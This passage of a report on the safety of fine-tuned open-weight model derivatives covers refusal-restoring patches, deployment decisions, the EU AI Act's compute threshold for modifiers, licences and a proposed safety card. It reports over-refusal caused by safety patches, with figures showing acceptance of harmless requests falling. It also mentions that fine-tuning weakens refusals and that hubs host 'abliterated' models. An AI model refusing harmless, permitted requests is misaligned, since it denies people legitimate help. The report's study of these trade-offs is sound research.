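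Repairs can be very effective on refusal tests. In tests by Seth and colleagues, one Llama-3.2-3B model originally refused 78.1% of harmful requests on average, but only 13.6% after training on code. The best patch raised the rate to 68.0%, retraining to 89.0% and unlearning to 99.1%. Retraining and unlearning raised it well above the original, so some of the gain may be over-refusal, which this average doesn't measure.

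The strength of a patch also needs careful adjustment. When Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A selective merge took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0% without reducing medical accuracy. But another patch, applied at full strength, lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy from about 51% to 20.7%.

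Seth and colleagues made all the weakened models in these tests, and they leave open whether their advice applies to strangers' derivatives. Han and Takahashi provide evidence on public derivatives. Their Safety Direction Adapter takes a safety direction v, similar to the refusal direction described earlier, from the official chat model and changes a weight matrix W in the derivative as follows:

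ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Setting λ = 0.2 makes the part of the matrix's output along v 20% stronger. Han and Takahashi can calculate the patch for a small model in one or two minutes and reuse it on other derivatives of the same parent. The table shows the average change in each score, in points. Higher is better in every column.

| Derivatives | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
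|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four from Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Four from Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Four from Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch improved both safety scores in every group, but the models also refused more harmless requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance of harmless requests fell by more than either safety score rose. A more aggressive version raised the small Qwen models' resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but cut their acceptance of harmless requests from 26.3% to 4.6%.

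Averages also hide models that the patch made worse. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives lost 1 to 2 points on average across the four scores. In one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, acceptance of harmless requests fell by 4.8 points. When Han and Takahashi recalculated the patch using ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the model's acceptance rose by 1.2 points instead, so the choice of examples can determine whether a patch causes over-refusal.

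On the same Llama models, a steering method called SafetyLock raised the safety score by 5.8 points but reduced acceptance by 13.8 points. RESTA, the weight patch described earlier, gave about the same safety gain without that loss, so it may be the better choice where over-refusal is a serious problem.

A repair can also weaken the skill that made the derivative useful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which removes the parts of a LoRA update that conflict with the original safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the safest version reduced harmful replies from 6.9% to 2.5% but also lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. A slightly less safe version, with 3.2% harmful replies, kept accuracy at 67.8%. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA increased harmful replies and reduced accuracy.

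A repaired model is a new derivative, so it needs the full comparison with its parent again. The tester should use different prompts from those used to build the patch or adjust its strength.

### Deciding whether to deploy

The table assumes that the download has passed its security checks and that the tester has set a limit for each measure.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the parent | Test the model on its own against fixed limits, or choose another |
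| All measures are within their limits, with reasoning on and off if the model reasons | Accept this exact file with the tested settings |
| No clear change, but the test could have missed an unacceptable one | Test with more prompts before deciding |
| Harmful compliance is too high, but general ability is intact | Repair the model and repeat the comparison |
| Many replies are incoherent | Reject it for general chat, or test it in the format of its intended task |
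| Harmful compliance, over-refusal or lost ability is still beyond its limit after repair | Reject it and use the parent or another derivative |

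## Who could test derivatives, and who has to

A basic safety test of a small derivative costs about a dollar in computing, so cost alone can't explain why so few people run one. Five parties could run one: the flagship's developer, the fine-tuner, the repackager, the hub, and the deployer, meaning the company or person who puts the model to use. EU law requires hardly any of them to do so.

### What each party knows and can change

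The flagship's developer has the best tests and the most money. It knows how its own chat model scored and can pay experts to attack it. But Toh and Jain point out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't monitor that copy, update its safeguards or revoke access, and learns nothing about the derivatives people make from it. Developers now mostly test their own releases. They could help people who test derivatives by publishing exact harmful compliance rates and some of their test prompts.

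Only the fine-tuner knows exactly what went into the training, and they can most easily add safety examples and train again. But the fine-tuner may be a hobbyist with one graphics card and no experience of safety testing. Most fine-tunes' model cards contain no safety information.

Repackagers know less about the training, but the largest ones reach far more people. They can choose the number of bits, the calibration text and the chat template, or decline to convert a model. They already download and process every model they convert, so a short test would add relatively little work. LM Studio instead states in a disclaimer that it didn't create the models.

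The hub has the most information about derivatives because it holds every public file, declared parent and download count. It can't repair a model, but it can put a warning on the model's page or remove the model. Hugging Face scans files for malware but doesn't routinely test how the models behave.

The deployer knows who will use the model, with which system prompt and which tools. It can add filters, limit the model's permissions or pick another model. Deployers range from hospitals with a compliance department to one person with a laptop. A company that tests a derivative usually has no reason to publish the result.

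### The one-third rule for modifiers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for models and for the systems people build with them. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. They apply only to the provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses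 more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Hardly any fine-tune comes close. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so for a model with 8 billion parameters:

- Original training on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tuning uses about one part in 1.5 million of the original model's training compute. To reach the one-third threshold, the fine-tune's maker would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many. On a graphics card that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the fine-tuning takes 20 minutes, and reaching the threshold would take 19 years.

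A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure can instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Reaching the lower threshold with the 8-billion-parameter model would still take training on about 700 billion tokens.

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission doesn't specify whether successive modifications are counted together. This hardly matters for hobbyists, since a hundred rounds of the same fine-tuning would take less than 0.01% of the computing used to train the original model. Merging and simple quantization involve no training.

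A maker can check the criterion without running the model, and because the criterion is relative, it treats large and small models alike. But it measures changes in safety poorly, since even a short fine-tuning run on harmless data can greatly weaken refusals.

The threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle decide that removing refusals from a very capable flagship model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if that took very little computing. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a firmer line, under which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" above the one-third threshold. It also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

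A better criterion would be based on behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses two approaches. One compares the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and the other relies on proxies such as the computing and data used. The first is close to the comparison of parent and derivative described earlier. Its drawback as a legal test is that somebody has to make the comparison before anyone knows who is responsible.

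### The duties that remain

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold rarely has to test for safety. The model rules require safety evaluation only for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The modifier's main duties, which cover only the modification, are to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation duty does not apply if the model is free, open and without systemic risk.

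| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | Duty to test safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of an open model without systemic risk | Copyright policy, training-data summary | No |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All model duties, including risk assessment and incident reports | Yes |
| Modifier below the threshold | None as a model provider | No |
| Modifier above it, open model without systemic risk | Copyright policy and data summary for the modification | No |
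| Modifier above it, parent with systemic risk | All duties for systemic-risk models | Yes |
| Hub hosting other people's models | None as their provider | No |
| Builder of a high-risk system | Risk management, conformity assessment, registration | Yes, for the whole system |

The model rules may not apply to a true hobbyist at all, because they cover placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free.

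It is unclear who is responsible for a modified model below the threshold. Orrick reads the Commission's silence as implying that the original provider stays responsible, unless someone else markets the modified model under their own name. Hobbyists usually publish under their own account names, but by the computing criterion they are not providers. Modifiers have no duty to tell the original developer what they changed. Orrick suggests that developers demand reports and audit rights by contract, but an open licence has to let people modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but it is unsettled whether a developer could also require a safety test without losing the open-source exemption.

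If a developer quantizes its own flagship model, the European Commission counts the copy as the same model, so the developer's duties extend to it. Oddly, an outside repackager who makes an identical copy has no such duties.

The European Commission's AI Act help desk still gives the one-third criterion but notes that it may change as people use more computing for modifications. The main change in 2026 was enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build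 on other people's models. It prefers technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers where those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. None of these measures directly applies to a fine-tuner who isn't a provider.

A deployer's duties under the AI Act depend more on how it uses a model than on which model it uses. According to the European Commission, an employer that gives its staff access to a model already on the market does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act. But a company that builds a derivative into a tool for ranking job applicants has made a high-risk system. It must manage the risks, keep logs and pass a conformity assessment, and whoever uses the tool must assign competent people to oversee it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking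 system can also become high-risk when someone gives it a new purpose.

A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, but many other systems have no specific duties. When the Commission prepared the Act, it expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements.

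### Licences and hub rules

Licences for flagship models mainly restrict what people may do with a model. Chae and colleagues compared the usage policies of Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five prohibit harmful, illegal and deceptive uses. Gemma's policy also covers sexually explicit content, and DeepSeek's covers military use. Llama users who break the rules can lose their licence, and Google can restrict a Gemma user's access. None of the terms that Chae and colleagues list requires anyone to test a derivative.

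Most of the popular models lack even these restrictions. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, and only 21.2% had a usage policy that the study counted. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but their model cards don't mention it, and most carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Chae and colleagues doubt that developers could enforce such policies in court. American judges have been sceptical of terms that users never accepted and could reach only through a link. Copyright, on which open-source licences rest, may not protect model weights. Developers can also rarely find out what people do with copies on their own machines. Many derivatives carry a different licence from their parents, which suggests that nobody polices the terms closely, although some of the changes may be legitimate.

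Hubs enforce their rules on malware more visibly. Hugging Face disabled the malicious models that researchers reported in November 2026. But the model card sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and many models have no card at all. The site also hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, which have been modified not to refuse requests, so it evidently doesn't remove models for that alone.

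### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for every open-weight model, alongside a standard usage policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. The card would record the exact parent version, any merging, and other models whose output went into the training data. It would also describe the safety training and how the model responded to direct and rephrased harmful requests, role-play and jailbreaks.

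The most important rule for derivatives is that safety claims apply only to one release and checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. They could refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word. Any fine-tuning would require at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios.

For the Gemma coding model described earlier, the card would name Google's chat model as the parent and Composer 2.5 and Fable 5 as sources of training data. The boxes for results on harmful requests would be empty, so readers could at least see that the test was missing.

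Applied literally, the rule is too strict for repackagers, because a re-upload with the same checksum needs no new evaluation and an 8-bit copy usually needs only a quick check. The proposal is also too lenient, because benchmark results are optional and Chae and colleagues rank information about a model's origins above them. That information helps in finding the right parent, but identical training recipes can produce models with quite different compliance rates, so a full account of the training can't replace measuring compliance.

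### The burden on hobbyists

Critics may object that hobbyists can't bear this burden and would fill in the form without testing anything. Chae and colleagues discuss a related objection, that mandatory disclosures often impose costs and inform nobody. They answer that such failures mostly concern ordinary consumers, whereas people who build on models have technical skills. This answer is less convincing for someone who downloads a chat model to a laptop. Chae and colleagues also accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hub.

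The critics are probably right about the form. It has nine sections and dozens of boxes, and a maker can tick "regression testing for safety degradation performed" in a second. In Han and Takahashi's audit, the safety notes on existing cards were a poor guide to how a model behaved. Chae and colleagues leave open how to measure whether their system would reduce misuse.

The test itself is less of a burden, especially if someone else runs it. A hobbyist could provide only the exact parent model, the type of change and a description of the training data. A hub or repackager could test the derivative once its downloads pass a threshold.

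A hub could afford the computing. At $1 each, testing the roughly 44,000 repositories that get nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads would cost $44,000. The real cost could be higher or lower, because many of these models don't generate text and others are far larger than 8 billion parameters. But at 15 minutes of staff time per model, the work would take 11,000 hours, or about six years for one full-time employee. The hub would therefore need to automate the test and have people examine only the models that do much worse than their parents.

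The threshold should be based on recent downloads, including downloads of a fine-tune's quantized copies. The hub would have to keep some test prompts secret and run unfamiliar models in isolation, in case their files contain malicious code. Publishing the scores could help people find the most compliant models, but makers already advertise those as "uncensored".

Large repackagers could start sooner because they don't need anyone's agreement. A repackager that converts a fine-tune into five GGUF files could test the Q4_K_M version against the official chat model to measure the combined effect of fine-tuning and quantization. The result would probably hold for the larger files too, but any file below 4 bits would need its own test. Refusing to convert models that fail would be less effective, because another account could publish the same files within hours.

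A deployer could use these results to choose a model, but would still have to test it with the deployer's own system prompt, tools and typical user requests, which neither the hub nor the repackager can know.
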